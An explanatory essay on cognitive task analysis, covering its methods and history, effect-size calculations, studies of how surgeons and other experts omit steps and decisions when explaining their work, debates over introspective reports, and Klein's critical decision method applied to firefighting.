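# Cognitive task analysis: making expert knowledge explicit so that it can be taught

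## What cognitive task analysis is

Cognitive task analysis (CTA) is a family of interview and observation methods for finding out what an expert notices, judges and decides during a task, as well as what the expert visibly does. Analysts use it mainly to build training. Surgeons, firefighters and electronics technicians know things that aren't in their manuals, so a course based only on a manual will omit them. More recently, researchers have tried something similar with a chess program stronger than any human player, to see whether people can learn ideas from it that they don't already use.

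Changing a wheel takes judgment that a list of physical steps can leave out. *Behavioral task analysis* (Bell, Andrews and colleagues, 2010) reproduces a US Department of Defense scheme that breaks the task into subtasks, such as removing the lug nuts, and the subtasks into elements, such as "apply counterclockwise torque to the lug nuts with a lug wrench". A novice with that list can turn a wrench, but a roadside mechanic also checks that the ground will hold the jack, and loosens the nuts while the tyre is still on the road because a raised wheel would spin. The mechanic feels whether a stiff nut is about to turn or round off, and decides whether to lean harder, fetch another tool or call a tow truck. The scheme's definition of a task includes perceptions and decisions, but its sample steps are all manual actions.

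The feel of the stiff nut is a cue, a perceptible feature of a situation that changes what the expert concludes or does. The choice between more force and a tow truck is a decision point, a moment in a task when the expert could reasonably have acted differently. Loosening the nuts before lifting the car has probably become automatic for a mechanic with twenty years in the job, who may not think to mention it. Automaticity means performing a practised skill with little conscious attention, which makes its steps hard to report. Tacit knowledge is the general term for knowledge that a person uses but does not, or cannot readily, put into words. Elicitation means getting knowledge out of an expert by questions, tasks or observation.

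The philosopher Michael Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension*, started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example was riding a bicycle, which he could do without being able to tell how he kept his balance (Polanyi, 1962, *Tacit Knowing*). He explained that a cyclist relies on many small sensations while attending to staying upright, and argued that people are unsure or ignorant of whatever they know only by relying on it in this way. They can turn their full attention to one of the sensations and name it, but it then loses its meaning, which lay in what it contributed to the whole.

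Read strictly, Polanyi's account would leave an interviewer little to do. CTA assumes that experts can explain much of what they usually leave unsaid if someone asks about the right moment in the right way. They can probably explain why they called the tow truck, even if they may never be able to explain how they balance on a bicycle. Polanyi's account also implies that a cue makes little sense outside its situation, which suggests asking about cues in context. *Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) places the same emphasis on context, using the hypothetical example of a human resources director who must allocate resources during a rapid shift to home-working. An observer can see the moment of decision and the steps that follow it, but the interviewer wants to learn about the cues, time pressure, employees' worries and past experience behind the decision, which are much harder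 to see.

*Cognitive Task Analysis*, by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, gives two widely used definitions of CTA. Laura Militello and Robert Hutton focus on the task, and say that CTA identifies the "cognitive skills, or mental demands" needed to perform it proficiently. Jan Maarten Schraagen, Susan Chipman and Valerie Shalin's definition is about the person, and covers the knowledge, thought processes and goal structures that underlie visible performance. A course designer can use both, since a list of demands suggests what trainees should practise, while a description of an expert's knowledge is closer to the content of a lesson.

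### Stages and techniques

A full analysis usually has five stages.

1. Collect preliminary knowledge. The analyst reads manuals, learns the vocabulary and picks the tasks and experts that merit the effort. This may take several weeks, as Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, notes. One shortcut that Militello helped to develop, the Task Diagram, takes twenty minutes or less: the expert splits the task into three to six steps and points out which of them need difficult thinking.
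2. Identify how the knowledge is represented. Some expertise is mostly an ordered procedure, some is a set of categories, and some is a picture of how a machine or a body works. The answer affects which technique suits the next stage.
3. Elicit the knowledge, with techniques chosen to fit.
4. Analyse and verify. The analyst sorts the notes or transcripts into steps, cues and decisions, then takes the result back to the expert, and preferably to other experts, for correction.
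5. Format the results for use, as a course, a checklist, a simulator scenario or the rules of a computer program.

Brown and colleagues instead divide the process into three phases: elicitation, analysis and representation. By "representation" they mean the finished product, a table or map that practitioners can understand, whereas the second of the five stages concerns the form the knowledge takes for the expert. Analysts do not always go through the stages just once. Seamster and Redding, in *Designing Cognitive Task Analysis*, describe large projects in which analysts start each stage with the findings of the one before, analyse them more deeply and use the result to decide what data to collect next.

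Militello points to a survey by Kenneth Yates and David Feldon that classified over 100 cognitive task analysis techniques. A widely used grouping by the psychologist Nancy Cooke has three families, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reading Summary* (2005) lists as observations and interviews, process tracing, and conceptual techniques. Later classifications add formal models.

- Observation and interview: the analyst watches the work and asks about it, either freely or with set questions.
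- Process tracing: the analyst records what the expert does, and often what the expert says aloud, in the course of a particular task.
- Conceptual techniques: the expert sorts, rates or links the important ideas of the field, and the analyst works out from the pattern how those ideas hang together.
- Formal models: the analyst writes an explicit model of the thinking, often a computer simulation, and checks whether it reproduces what people do.

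Among these families, interviews depend on the expert's memory and ability to explain, while conceptual techniques require only judgments about which things belong together. Conceptual techniques may therefore capture some structure that the expert could not put into words, but a concept map does not describe what to do when an alarm sounds. Interviews still dominate in practice. Of 80 studies published between 1993 and 2019 that used CTA to understand real clinical decisions, 73 collected data through interviews and 27 through observation, and many used more than one source.

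*Some guidelines for conducting a cognitive task analysis* (2001) gives three criteria for success: the analyst makes a useful discovery about the skill, communicates it to the people who will design something from it, and has a meaningful effect on the design. A long list of cues is not enough, because an analyst can easily meet the first criterion and fail the other two.

### Origins

CTA grew out of dissatisfaction with an older method, behavioural task analysis. Early in the twentieth century Frederick Taylor and Frank and Lillian Gilbreth studied factory workers to raise output, and the Gilbreths devised a notation, "therbligs", for the separate motions in a job. Behaviourism, which dominated American psychology for half a century, supplied a compatible theory in which a task was a chain of stimuli and responses, and unobservable mental processes had no place in the explanation. During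 the Second World War the armed forces had to train large numbers of people quickly on complex equipment, and behavioural task analysis developed from that work. As Bell and colleagues describe it, the analyst observes a performance, describes it in words, breaks the description into ever smaller procedures, and attaches to each one the conditions that precede it and a measurable outcome. By the late 1970s all the US military services had adopted training-design systems in which task analysis was a critical phase.

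This method suits jobs made up mostly of visible, predictable actions, and machines were taking over those jobs. In the 1960s the British psychologist John Annett and colleagues had already moved partly away from it with hierarchical task analysis, which breaks work down into goals and subgoals. Annett explains in *Hierarchical Task Analysis* that the analyst continues the breakdown until he or she finds the physical or cognitive source of a performance failure. Militello dates the phrase "cognitive task analysis" to the late 1970s, when researchers were discussing how to help novices think more like experts.

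Builders of expert systems, which are programs that reason with knowledge taken from human specialists, ran into the same difficulty. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum (1977) named acquiring this knowledge as one of the field's important technical problems. *Learning Linear Causal Models* calls the difficulties that builders met while interviewing and testing experts the "knowledge bottleneck". The commercial boom of the 1980s made the bottleneck urgent, and a 1986 workshop on knowledge acquisition, planned for some 40 specialists, attracted about 120 submitted papers. Expert systems also tested the interview results severely, because the programs, unlike students, could not fill gaps in an explanation with common sense.

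The US Air Force, meanwhile, wanted computer tutors that would teach technicians to find faults in electronic equipment. To coach reasoning, a tutor needs a model of good reasoning, so the researchers had to study how skilled technicians narrowed down a fault. *Behavioral and Cognitive Strategies* (2019) lists 1990 work by Alan Lesgold, Susanne Lajoie and colleagues as an application of CTA to technical troubleshooting. PARI, an interview that records the precursor, action, result and interpretation of each step in fault-finding, also came from such Air Force projects.

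Another line of work came from field studies of decisions under time pressure. Much laboratory research on decisions gave carefully defined tasks to university students, and it led to the advice to set criteria, generate several options and compare them. Militello, who belongs to the rival school and so is not a neutral judge, argues that this advice soon fails when there is no time to gather information, and that there is limited evidence that people decide this way even when they have time. In 1989, researchers who wanted to study skilled people in their own surroundings met and coined the name "naturalistic decision making". In 1991 Militello joined one of the movement's centres, the psychologist Gary Klein's small company Klein Associates. Staff there interviewed F-15 pilots about dogfighting, critical care nurses about premature infants and female heads of household about laundry stains.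 Their main tool was the critical decision method, an interview that goes through one difficult past incident several times.

The older method, behavioural task analysis, is still used and overlaps with cognitive task analysis. Bell and colleagues point out that a cognitive analysis has to start from an observable purpose and performance, and that modern behavioural analysts include detecting, recognising and deciding in their descriptions. They recommend behavioural analysis for tasks that can be taught as a list of discrete steps, as most wheel changes can, and cognitive analysis where performance depends on interpretation, troubleshooting or other problem solving.

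### Effect size

To find out whether a course built on CTA beats an ordinary one, researchers can give both groups of trainees the same test and compare the average scores. The trouble starts when somebody wants to compare several such studies, because one may count errors and another may award marks out of 100. An effect size puts the results on a common scale. It is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the spread of scores within the groups:

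d = (M₁ − M₂) / S

Here M₁ is the average score of the group that took the new course and M₂ that of the comparison group. S is the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how far individual scores typically lie from their own group's average:

S = √{ [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) }

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the groups and s₁ and s₂ the groups' separate standard deviations.

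In small samples d tends to come out too large. The statistician Larry Hedges (1981), in *Distribution Theory for Glass's Estimator of Effect Size and Related Estimators*, calculated the size of this bias and derived a correction. The corrected figure is Hedges's g:

g = d × [1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9)]

The bracket closely approximates Hedges's exact factor. (Hedges wrote plain g for the uncorrected figure; the letters changed places later.) MRC CBU's *How do I compute a Hedge's g from a Cohen's d*, a Cambridge statistics note, gives the formula in this form, with the remark that the bias is not very great once the total sample exceeds 20.

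Suppose ten trainees take a CTA-based course and average 68 points on the final test, while ten take the ordinary course and average 60, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. Then d = 8/10 = 0.80. The correction is 1 − 3/71, or 0.958, so g = 0.77. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee from the CTA-based course did better than about 78% of the comparison group. With the same means and standard deviations, g would be 0.72 for five trainees per group and 0.78 for twenty.

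A single study of this size settles very little. Hedges gives an approximate variance for g, which in the present notation is

variance ≈ (n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂) + g² / [2(n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

For the example with ten people per group, this comes to 0.216, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 1.68. The new course might be slightly worse than the old one or much better. Reviewers therefore average the effect sizes of many studies to narrow the interval, but averaging does not reduce bias. Hedges considers experiments with five people per group in which the researcher takes the standard deviation from the comparison group alone. Each uncorrected result then overstates the true effect by about 25%, and combining more such experiments only "estimates the wrong quantity more precisely".

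Unreliable tests, by contrast, make the effect size smaller, because random error in the marking adds to the spread of scores and so increases S. If 81% of the variance in scores reflects real differences between trainees and the rest is random error, a true effect of 1.0 will show up as 0.9. The effect size also depends on who is in the study, since similar trainees have a smaller spread of scores. The same eight-point gain is an effect of 0.8 in a study where the standard deviation is 10 points and 1.6 in one where it is 5.

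## What experts leave out when they explain their work

An adult asked for 3 plus 4 answers 7 and can't say how, because the answer came straight from memory. Asked for 17 × 45, the same adult can usually report that 7 times 45 made 315, that there was a 3 to carry and that the last step was an addition. Ericsson and Simon (1980) use sums like these in *Verbal Reports as Data* to explain their model, in which people can report only what they are attending to, or what they attended to earlier and still remember. Short-term memory holds the current material, perhaps four familiar items at a time. Intermediate results pass through it when the adult works out 17 × 45, but not when the adult recalls the answer to 3 plus 4.

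With practice, more of a task comes to resemble the addition. Ericsson and Simon compare the change to compiling a computer program. An interpreter works out each instruction as it comes, while a compiler translates the program beforehand into code that the machine runs directly. The compiled version is typically about ten times faster, but it is less flexible and its intermediate results can no longer be inspected. A practised skill likewise gains speed but loses flexibility and access to its intermediate results, so a novice may be able to describe a step that an expert cannot.

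This doesn't always take years. Ericsson and Simon discuss a 1935 experiment by Rees and Israel, who gave people a long series of anagrams scrambled in the same simple pattern. When an anagram had several solutions, people chose the one that fitted the pattern, but they did not report noticing it. They did notice more complicated patterns, presumably because they had to work them out.

### Surgeons who teach

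Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons as each taught a colonoscopy to a junior resident. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers. The researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, and afterwards asked them to add anything they had missed. The lead investigator then reviewed the tapes, questioned each surgeon closely, and drew up one list of 26 essential steps and another of decisions.

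While teaching, the surgeons had mentioned 61%, 46% and 50% of the steps. When the researchers gave credit only for explaining how to do a step, the scores fell to 50%, 30% and 26%. For decisions they were 43%, 25% and 38%. (The article's text gives the number of decisions as 14 and its appendix lists 16; only 16 produces the last two percentages.)

Sullivan and colleagues attribute the gaps to automaticity, and write that experts have "literally lost access" to what they do and decide. That can't be the whole explanation, because the list came from interviews with the same three surgeons, and at least one of them could state each item when asked. Some of the missing items may also have seemed too obvious to mention. The checklist begins with obtaining consent and checking that the equipment works, and a teacher who is already steering the scope has little reason to bring up either.

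A later study from the same university, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), examined how surgeons teach cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to open an airway. Three surgeons taught the procedure on film, and the researchers scored them against a list built from interviews with those three and three others. On average, the surgeons left out 10 of 14 items of clinical knowledge, 14 of 27 actions and 3.6 of 5 decisions, or 60% of the 46 items. In the interviews, they recalled 20 of the 46 unprompted and 31 with prompting.

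Prompting therefore recovered about eleven items but left fifteen still missing. The gain is probably real, but the comparison favours the interviews because the list was compiled from them. Automaticity is also a weaker explanation here than for colonoscopy. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, note that even expert surgeons do not perform a cricothyrotomy very often. The experts may simply have forgotten some of the missing steps.

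*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) compared three ways of having surgeons describe a procedure. The procedure was an emergency shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past a damaged femoral artery. Four trauma surgeons described it from memory, five described it with instruments and visual aids in front of them, and one, chosen at random, had a CTA interview. The interview produced an account about 70% more complete and accurate than free recall. Handling the instruments also helped surgeons describe the steps more fully. But because only one surgeon had the CTA interview, nobody can tell how much of the advantage came from the interview and how much from that surgeon.

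### The 70 percent figure

People who write about CTA often say that experts leave out 70% when they explain their work. In *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, a course outline for education researchers, Yates, Feldon and Clark say more exactly that experts describing a complex task omit about 70% of the *decisions* they make. The closest match comes from Clark and colleagues, whose unaided surgeons omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. The figure was 73% in the cricothyrotomy study and averaged about 65% for the three colonoscopy teachers.

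The number fairly summarizes these three studies if it refers to decisions. It is too high for actions, since the cricothyrotomy teachers omitted about half of them, and it is unrelated to the 70% improvement that Clark and colleagues found for their interview. The decision figures also come from ten surgeons at most, and Richard Clark and Maura Sullivan co-wrote both the colonoscopy and the shunt papers. Firefighters or programmers might leave out much more or much less.

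The way analysts compile the full list of steps can also inflate the omission rate. They usually pool several experts' accounts to fill the gaps in each, then count any step an expert did not mention as an omission, even though that expert may not use it. Suppose three surgeons each use eight steps in an operation, five that they all share and three that neither of the others uses. The pooled list has 5 + (3 × 3) = 14 steps. A surgeon who describes her own method perfectly will mention 8 of the 14, so analysts will record that she omitted 43%. If she forgets two of her eight steps, the recorded omission rate is 57% and the true rate is 25%. With six such surgeons, the list grows to 23 steps, and even a perfect account appears to omit 65%.

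Real lists are probably not as bad as this. Campbell and colleagues describe a cricothyrotomy list for which researchers interviewed six surgeons separately, had each correct his or her own document, merged the six, and sent the result back to the surgeons for revision. At that point a surgeon could object to a colleague's odd habit. But surgeons may agree that a step belongs in a good cricothyrotomy without doing it themselves, and the colonoscopy checklist of "essential" steps includes one that its compilers marked optional. The opposite error is also possible. If all six surgeons do something that none of them mentions, even under questioning, it never reaches the list, so nobody is counted as having omitted it. Researchers could avoid both errors for visible actions by scoring each surgeon's account against a film of his or her own operation, but a film doesn't show decisions.

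Physics offers a firmer standard, because the right answer does not depend on what other experts say. Cooke and Breedin (1994), in *Constructing naive theories of motion on the fly*, asked people to predict the path of a moving object, such as a ball rolling off a cliff, and then to explain the prediction in writing. Most participants were students, and some counted as "experienced" after only one college physics course, so the results bear on explanation in general more than on expertise. In the first experiment, 60 people made 720 predictions and got 453 right. The explanation was wrong or incomplete for 251 of those 453. Four wrong predictions came with a correct explanation.

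On average, experienced participants failed to explain half of their correct predictions, and inexperienced participants failed to explain 68%. In a second experiment, with 148 people, the figures were 33% and 75%. This time the researchers had asked for detailed explanations and supplied long examples, but the share of explanations that were merely descriptive or left something out fell only from 48% to 44%. The surgeons had also left things out despite being told to "be thorough".

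Cooke and Breedin marked strictly, so some people who failed to mention the ball's horizontal speed may well have known about it. Ranney (1994), in *Relative consistency and subjects' "theories" in domains such as naive physics*, criticised them for faulty test items and for lumping the data together too coarsely. Training improved the explanations in this study, but physics courses teach explanations along with answers, which an apprenticeship in an operating theatre may not do. For an interviewer, the greater problem is Cooke and Breedin's suggestion that people construct an explanation when asked for one, and that it may reveal very little about how they reached the prediction.

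### Whether people can report their own thinking

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, had already made that case for judgments and choices of all kinds. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone denied it.

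In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. The pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Students remembered the pairs but explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people in this position use a theory to infer a plausible cause, then mistake the inference for a memory. Their explanations can still be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, but an outside observer with the same theory would then be right too.

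For CTA, a wrong explanation from an expert is a worse problem than an omission. A second interview may recover what the expert left out, but a wrong reason given confidently looks just like knowledge, so an analyst may include it in the course.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that they were bad at picking them, and predicted the influences on people's responses no more accurately than the participants reported them. Even so, shoppers choosing between identical stockings face a very different task from a surgeon deciding where to cut.

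Ericsson and Simon accept that people gave inaccurate reports in studies of this kind, but blame the questions. Someone who never attended to a piece of information has no memory of it to report, so a question about it forces them to guess. Ericsson and Simon expect reports to be sound when people say what they are attending to during a task or, if it is short, immediately afterward. The question should concern a particular occasion rather than how the person usually works, and should not suggest an answer. A person who says "yes" to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" gives much weaker evidence than one who brings up X unasked. Asking people to explain themselves is riskier than asking them to think aloud, because it makes them attend to things they would otherwise have ignored.

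Both sides of the debate, Nisbett and Wilson on one and Ericsson and Simon on the other, use the same 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When they were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to one cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it. Fewer than a third reported the hint, even after persistent questions. Some had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which helped no one, yet all of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had played a part. Nisbett and Wilson therefore doubt the reports even of people who named the right hint. Ericsson and Simon point out, as others had not, that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did report the hint, and that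 the people who failed to report it were those to whom the answer had come all at once.

Ericsson and Simon do not expect good reports of fast recognition, and they note that people tend not to mention information that makes their next step immediately obvious. Observers had found the same in chess grandmasters considering their moves. People also fall silent when a task becomes very demanding. Unfortunately, these are likely to be the moments that most interest a course designer.

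The remaining dispute is about slow, deliberate thinking, where the evidence from experts is mixed. In *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?*, Feldon (2010) studied researchers at different levels of expertise as they designed a simulated experiment and analysed the data. Their explanations of their problem-solving were largely inaccurate, and errors were more frequent where abstract processes such as mental modelling were more common. Ericsson and Simon could answer that the researchers were explaining their thinking rather than thinking aloud, but CTA interviewers routinely ask for explanations. When a surgeon watches the tape and says that he paused to judge whether to push, he may be remembering the judgment or working out what a sensible surgeon would have done.

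### The objection that expertise has no rules to state

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that real expertise doesn't contain steps, even automatic ones that an expert might recover. They describe five stages of skill: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. A novice driver changes gear when the speedometer shows a certain number, while an expert driver sees a situation like many earlier ones and does what worked then. If an interviewer insists on a rule, the expert will recite a beginner's rule that he or she no longer uses.

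As evidence, the Dreyfuses had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, add up numbers read aloud at about one a second while he played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own. This suggests that he chose his moves without conscious calculation, but rules that had become automatic with practice would also have left his attention free for the sums. The result therefore doesn't settle whether the Dreyfuses or Ericsson and Simon are right.

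Polanyi's version of the objection, that a sensation loses its meaning when a person attends to it in isolation, is harder to answer. It applies to some of the colonoscopy decisions but not others. One item reads "Consider giving glucagon", a drug that relaxes the bowel, and a trainee who had not thought of it can benefit immediately. Another is to determine how hard one can push without causing harm. A trainee should know about this decision, but the list can't convey what too much resistance feels like.

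CTA can be useful for teaching without settling this argument, because a cue is worth including in a course if novices who learn it perform better, whether or not experts think that way. For example, Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar (1987) brought novices close to expert performance at sexing day-old chicks with a short lesson on what to look at. The Dreyfuses have little reason to object, since in their own account novices start with rules, which experience later replaces.

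However, the cue has to be accurate. A trainee who learned to judge stockings from the shoppers' reasons would be looking for differences between identical pairs. Changing the order of the stockings would have exposed the mistake, but interviewing the shoppers more thoroughly would not. An analyst therefore needs to check an expert's cue without relying on the expert's confidence, for example by testing whether it predicts the right answer in new cases and whether trainees who use it do better in a trial. Even a cue that passes may not be enough for a novice, who will still have to learn from practice what too much resistance feels like.

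## Interviewing experts about a past incident

Ericsson and Simon advised interviewers to ask about a particular occasion rather than about how a person usually works. The critical decision method (CDM) follows that advice, although the occasion may be more than a year before the interview. According to the *Critical Decision Method* page on his website, Gary Klein developed the method with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco while studying fireground commanders, the officers in charge at a fire, for the US Army Research Institute. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes the procedure and the thinking behind it.

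Experts handle routine cases automatically, so they have little to report about them. A completely new problem forces people to reason consciously, but everyone is a novice at it, so it reveals little about expertise. Klein and MacGregor therefore look for incidents in between, which were unusual enough to challenge the expert and might have been handled badly by someone with less experience.

### The steps of the interview

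The fireground version takes about two hours.

1. Choose an incident. The interviewer usually looks for one from the past three months. A fire officer picks the most recent fire that challenged him or her as a commander. Danger to life, departures from standard procedure and mistakes all make an incident more suitable.
2. Listen to the whole story. The officer tells it from the alarm onwards, and the interviewer interrupts as little as possible. This preserves the officer's own emphasis, and Klein and MacGregor found that it also made people more cooperative.
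3. Draw a timeline and a map. The interviewer works out the order of events and roughly how long each lasted, and the officer sketches the scene. Some of the times can be checked against the fire department's written report. Going over the events from a second angle also brings back detail, as it does for eyewitnesses in police interviews.
4. Mark changes in the expert's understanding. New information may make the expert's goals more specific, which Klein and MacGregor call an elaboration, or make the expert drop them for different ones, which they call a shift. The analyst notes the cues and goals at each change.
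5. Probe each decision point. The interviewer asks about moments when the expert weighed alternatives, and also about moments when the expert did not, but a less experienced officer might have acted differently.

Klein and MacGregor list eight types of probe for the last two steps. The examples come from their studies of firefighters, tank platoon leaders and military command staff.

| Probe | What it brings out | Example |
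|---|---|---|
| Options | The courses of action open at a decision point | Using a harness, a strap or a ladder belt for a rescue |
| Cues | What the expert saw, heard or smelled, and could tell apart | Smoke colour as a sign of how hot a fire was |
| Causal factors | The expert's understanding of how one thing affects another | Roof construction, which determined whether crews could go up |
| Goal shifts | The moment when the expert saw the situation differently | Giving up on saving a building and evacuating the residents |
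| Analogues | Earlier incidents that the expert drew on | A billboard had once fallen when its supports burned, so a commander moved the crowd back |
| Errors | Misjudgments, and the knowledge that would have prevented them | A cadet sited a tank lookout badly, unable to picture what other crews or the enemy could see |
| Hypotheticals | The expectations behind an action | What might have happened if a wildland commander had not acted |
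| Desired data | Information the expert needed but lacked | More exact positions for enemy and friendly forces |

The probes bring out rules, perceptual distinctions, causal patterns, analogies and judgments about what is typical, though Klein and MacGregor do not insist that these are separate kinds of knowledge. By their count, the errors probe brings out four of the five, more than any other probe. Analysts choose probes to suit the job. When Klein and MacGregor studied paramedics, they needed to know what a heart attack looks like, but they had no interest in perceptual cues when they studied information-systems staff.

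The objections in the previous section apply to some of the questions. In the fireground guide, the interviewer asks how the officer selected an option and what rule he or she was following. The Dreyfuses would expect the officer to reply with a beginner's rule. If the officer was following no rule, the interviewer is supposed to ask about analogies or familiar scenarios, but the first question has already suggested that there was a rule.

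### Recognition-primed decisions

Decision analysis formalises the advice to generate several options and compare them. People give each possible outcome a value and a probability, then choose the action with the highest expected value. But fireground commanders rarely reported considering more than one option. Klein and MacGregor explain this with the recognition-primed decision model, in which an expert recognises a situation as typical of a kind. This recognition gives the expert a sense of what is achievable, which cues to watch, what should happen next and how people normally respond.

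In the simplest case the expert just acts. A commander sees that a fire in a laundry chute has spread through the top floor, and calls a second alarm. With more time, a commander may first imagine the response being carried out, and if it would fail, modify it or reject it and turn to the next most typical response. One commander, who had to lift an unconscious woman from an overpass, considered three options one at a time without comparing them. He saw that the usual rescue harness wouldn't work, rejected a second standard piece of equipment, then thought through a ladder belt and used it.

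If the model is right, a course for commanders should concentrate on recognising situations, since experts seldom weigh options. *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* (Taynor, Klein and Thordsen, 1990) reports that in the first study of urban commanders, recognition of the situation triggered the action at 80% of decision points, and the commanders compared options at fewer than 12%. They often denied having made a decision, though they readily agreed that someone else might have acted differently. In a second study, inexperienced commanders deliberated more about options than experienced ones did.

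Taynor and colleagues then used the method at a large forest fire, where 17 senior commanders were directing thousands of firefighters and had more time. The researchers worked at the command posts while the fire was still burning, so memory was less of a problem than usual. Across 110 decision points, the commanders again relied mostly on recognition, especially in decisions about the fire itself. But 28% of the critical incidents concerned organisation and negotiation, and in these the commanders mostly compared several options side by side. The model therefore seems to describe how people decide within their main expertise, but perhaps not how they decide when organising or negotiating.

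These percentages depend on what commanders remembered and on how researchers classified it. Klein and MacGregor call their analysis of decision points "largely inferential". A commander who compared two options for a second or so might well not remember it, and researchers would then count the decision as recognition.

Klein and MacGregor found that cues were particularly hard to obtain for recognition-primed decisions and easier to obtain when the expert had had time to deliberate, as Ericsson and Simon would have predicted.

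### From a fire to a list of cues

Klein and MacGregor print one complete account, from a fire chief who had dealt with an overturned tanker truck on a motorway ramp 18 months earlier. On his way he saw a huge column of black smoke, well away from the address the dispatcher had given, and drove towards it. He found the truck on its side in flames, people abandoning their cars and a second tanker about fifty feet behind. Within about thirty seconds he had learned from the injured driver that the truck was carrying a full load of jet fuel. He radioed for a rescue unit, for police to stop the traffic and for a unit that could spray foam. The crews took more than an hour to contain the fire, and during that time a storm sewer exploded behind him.

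There is no cue inventory beside the account, but applying their method to it gives something like this:

| Cue | Conclusion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Black smoke far from the reported address | The address is wrong | Drives to the smoke and radios a correction |
| Tank ruptured lengthwise, not split in half | Less danger of an explosion | Goes to the people helping the driver |
| Driver says he has a full load of jet fuel | Crews will need foam | Calls for a foam unit |
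| Nearest hydrant some distance away | No hydrant water for about 15 minutes | Crew starts with a smaller hose connected to the engine |
| Flames intense but burning straight up | Fire unlikely to spread much, though pockets of fuel may explode | Holds crews back until protective water streams are in place |
| Storm sewer explodes | Burning fuel is in the sewers, too much for one commander | Calls another alarm and gives the sewers to the next chief |

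Setting the account out like this shows what the interviewer still has to ask. The chief "breathed a sigh of relief" when he saw the rupture, but the account leaves out why a lengthwise rupture is safer, which a trainee would need to know. It also isn't clear how he knew, since he had never been to a tanker fire. He might have been thinking of another kind of fire, or of a lecture, and the interviewer could use the probe about analogues to find out. The second tanker made the fire particularly hazardous, but the account includes nothing he did about it. The weather, which is on Klein and MacGregor's checklist for fires, is also missing, although flames that burn straight up suggest there was little wind.

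The analyst has to make judgments too. The sewer explosion could count as a shift, because it changed the chief's view of the whole incident. But he kept his goals for the tanker and handed the new problem to someone else, which looks more like an elaboration.

A larger inventory comes from *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues*, for which researchers interviewed 15 experienced firefighters in the UK and 15 in Nigeria for between one and two and a half hours each. They found 134 decision points and 41 different cues. (Results from the project have also appeared with 31 firefighters and 42 cues, and the same 134 decision points.) The researchers sorted the cues into five types:

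- safety cues, such as a cracked wall or gas cylinders in the building;
- cues to the nature of the problem, such as the colour and texture of smoke;
- environmental cues, such as wind direction and the distance to a hydrant;
- emotive cues, such as cries for help or a panicking crowd;
- command cues, such as the number of fire engines present, since in the UK a more senior officer takes over when there are five.

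Many of the inventory's entries would be little use to a trainee, who would notice the "size of fire" without an expert's help. The interviews are more informative. A British crew commander explained that if smoke comes out of an opened door and is then suddenly sucked back in, the fire is short of oxygen and the crew should pull the door shut. The inventory records this only as "smoke behaviour (flashovers, backdrafts)", which omits the sequence to look for and what to do in response.

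Some of the experts' cues also need qualifying. A Nigerian watch commander said that a fire with white or light smoke is not dangerous, but the researchers warn that a building with no visible smoke or flame may still be unsafe to enter. A British officer took a crowd shouting for help as a strong sign of a serious fire, but a Nigerian colleague had seen crowds scream at small ones. More interviews would probably produce more opinions, so finding out how far to trust a cue would require comparing it with what happened at many fires.

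The researchers draw one conclusion that the method can't support. They reject, for experts, an older theory that emotional arousal reduces the number of cues people notice. Their reason is that none of the firefighters described being distracted in this way, even in the twelve incidents with deaths and heavy losses. But a commander who failed to notice a cue could not report it.

### Applied cognitive task analysis

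Conducting a CDM interview takes practice, and the US Navy wanted a method its busy course designers could learn quickly. The designers' manual recommended interviewing experts but gave little guidance on how to do it. *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) describes a simplified version in four parts. The interviewer no longer has to find one rich incident and get the expert to tell it in order, which is difficult.

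The interviewer starts with the task diagram, a short interview to identify the steps that require difficult thinking, so that later questions can focus on them. In the second part, the knowledge audit, the interviewer asks for brief examples of abilities that earlier research had associated with experts. These include working out how a situation arose and where it is heading, noticing what novices miss, improvising, spotting anomalies, monitoring one's own performance and knowing when equipment is misleading. After each example, the interviewer asks which cues and strategies the expert used and why a novice would find it difficult. One fire commander explained that two firefighters searching a smoke-filled building both stop, hold their breath and listen. Novices sometimes mistake their own breathing for a victim's.

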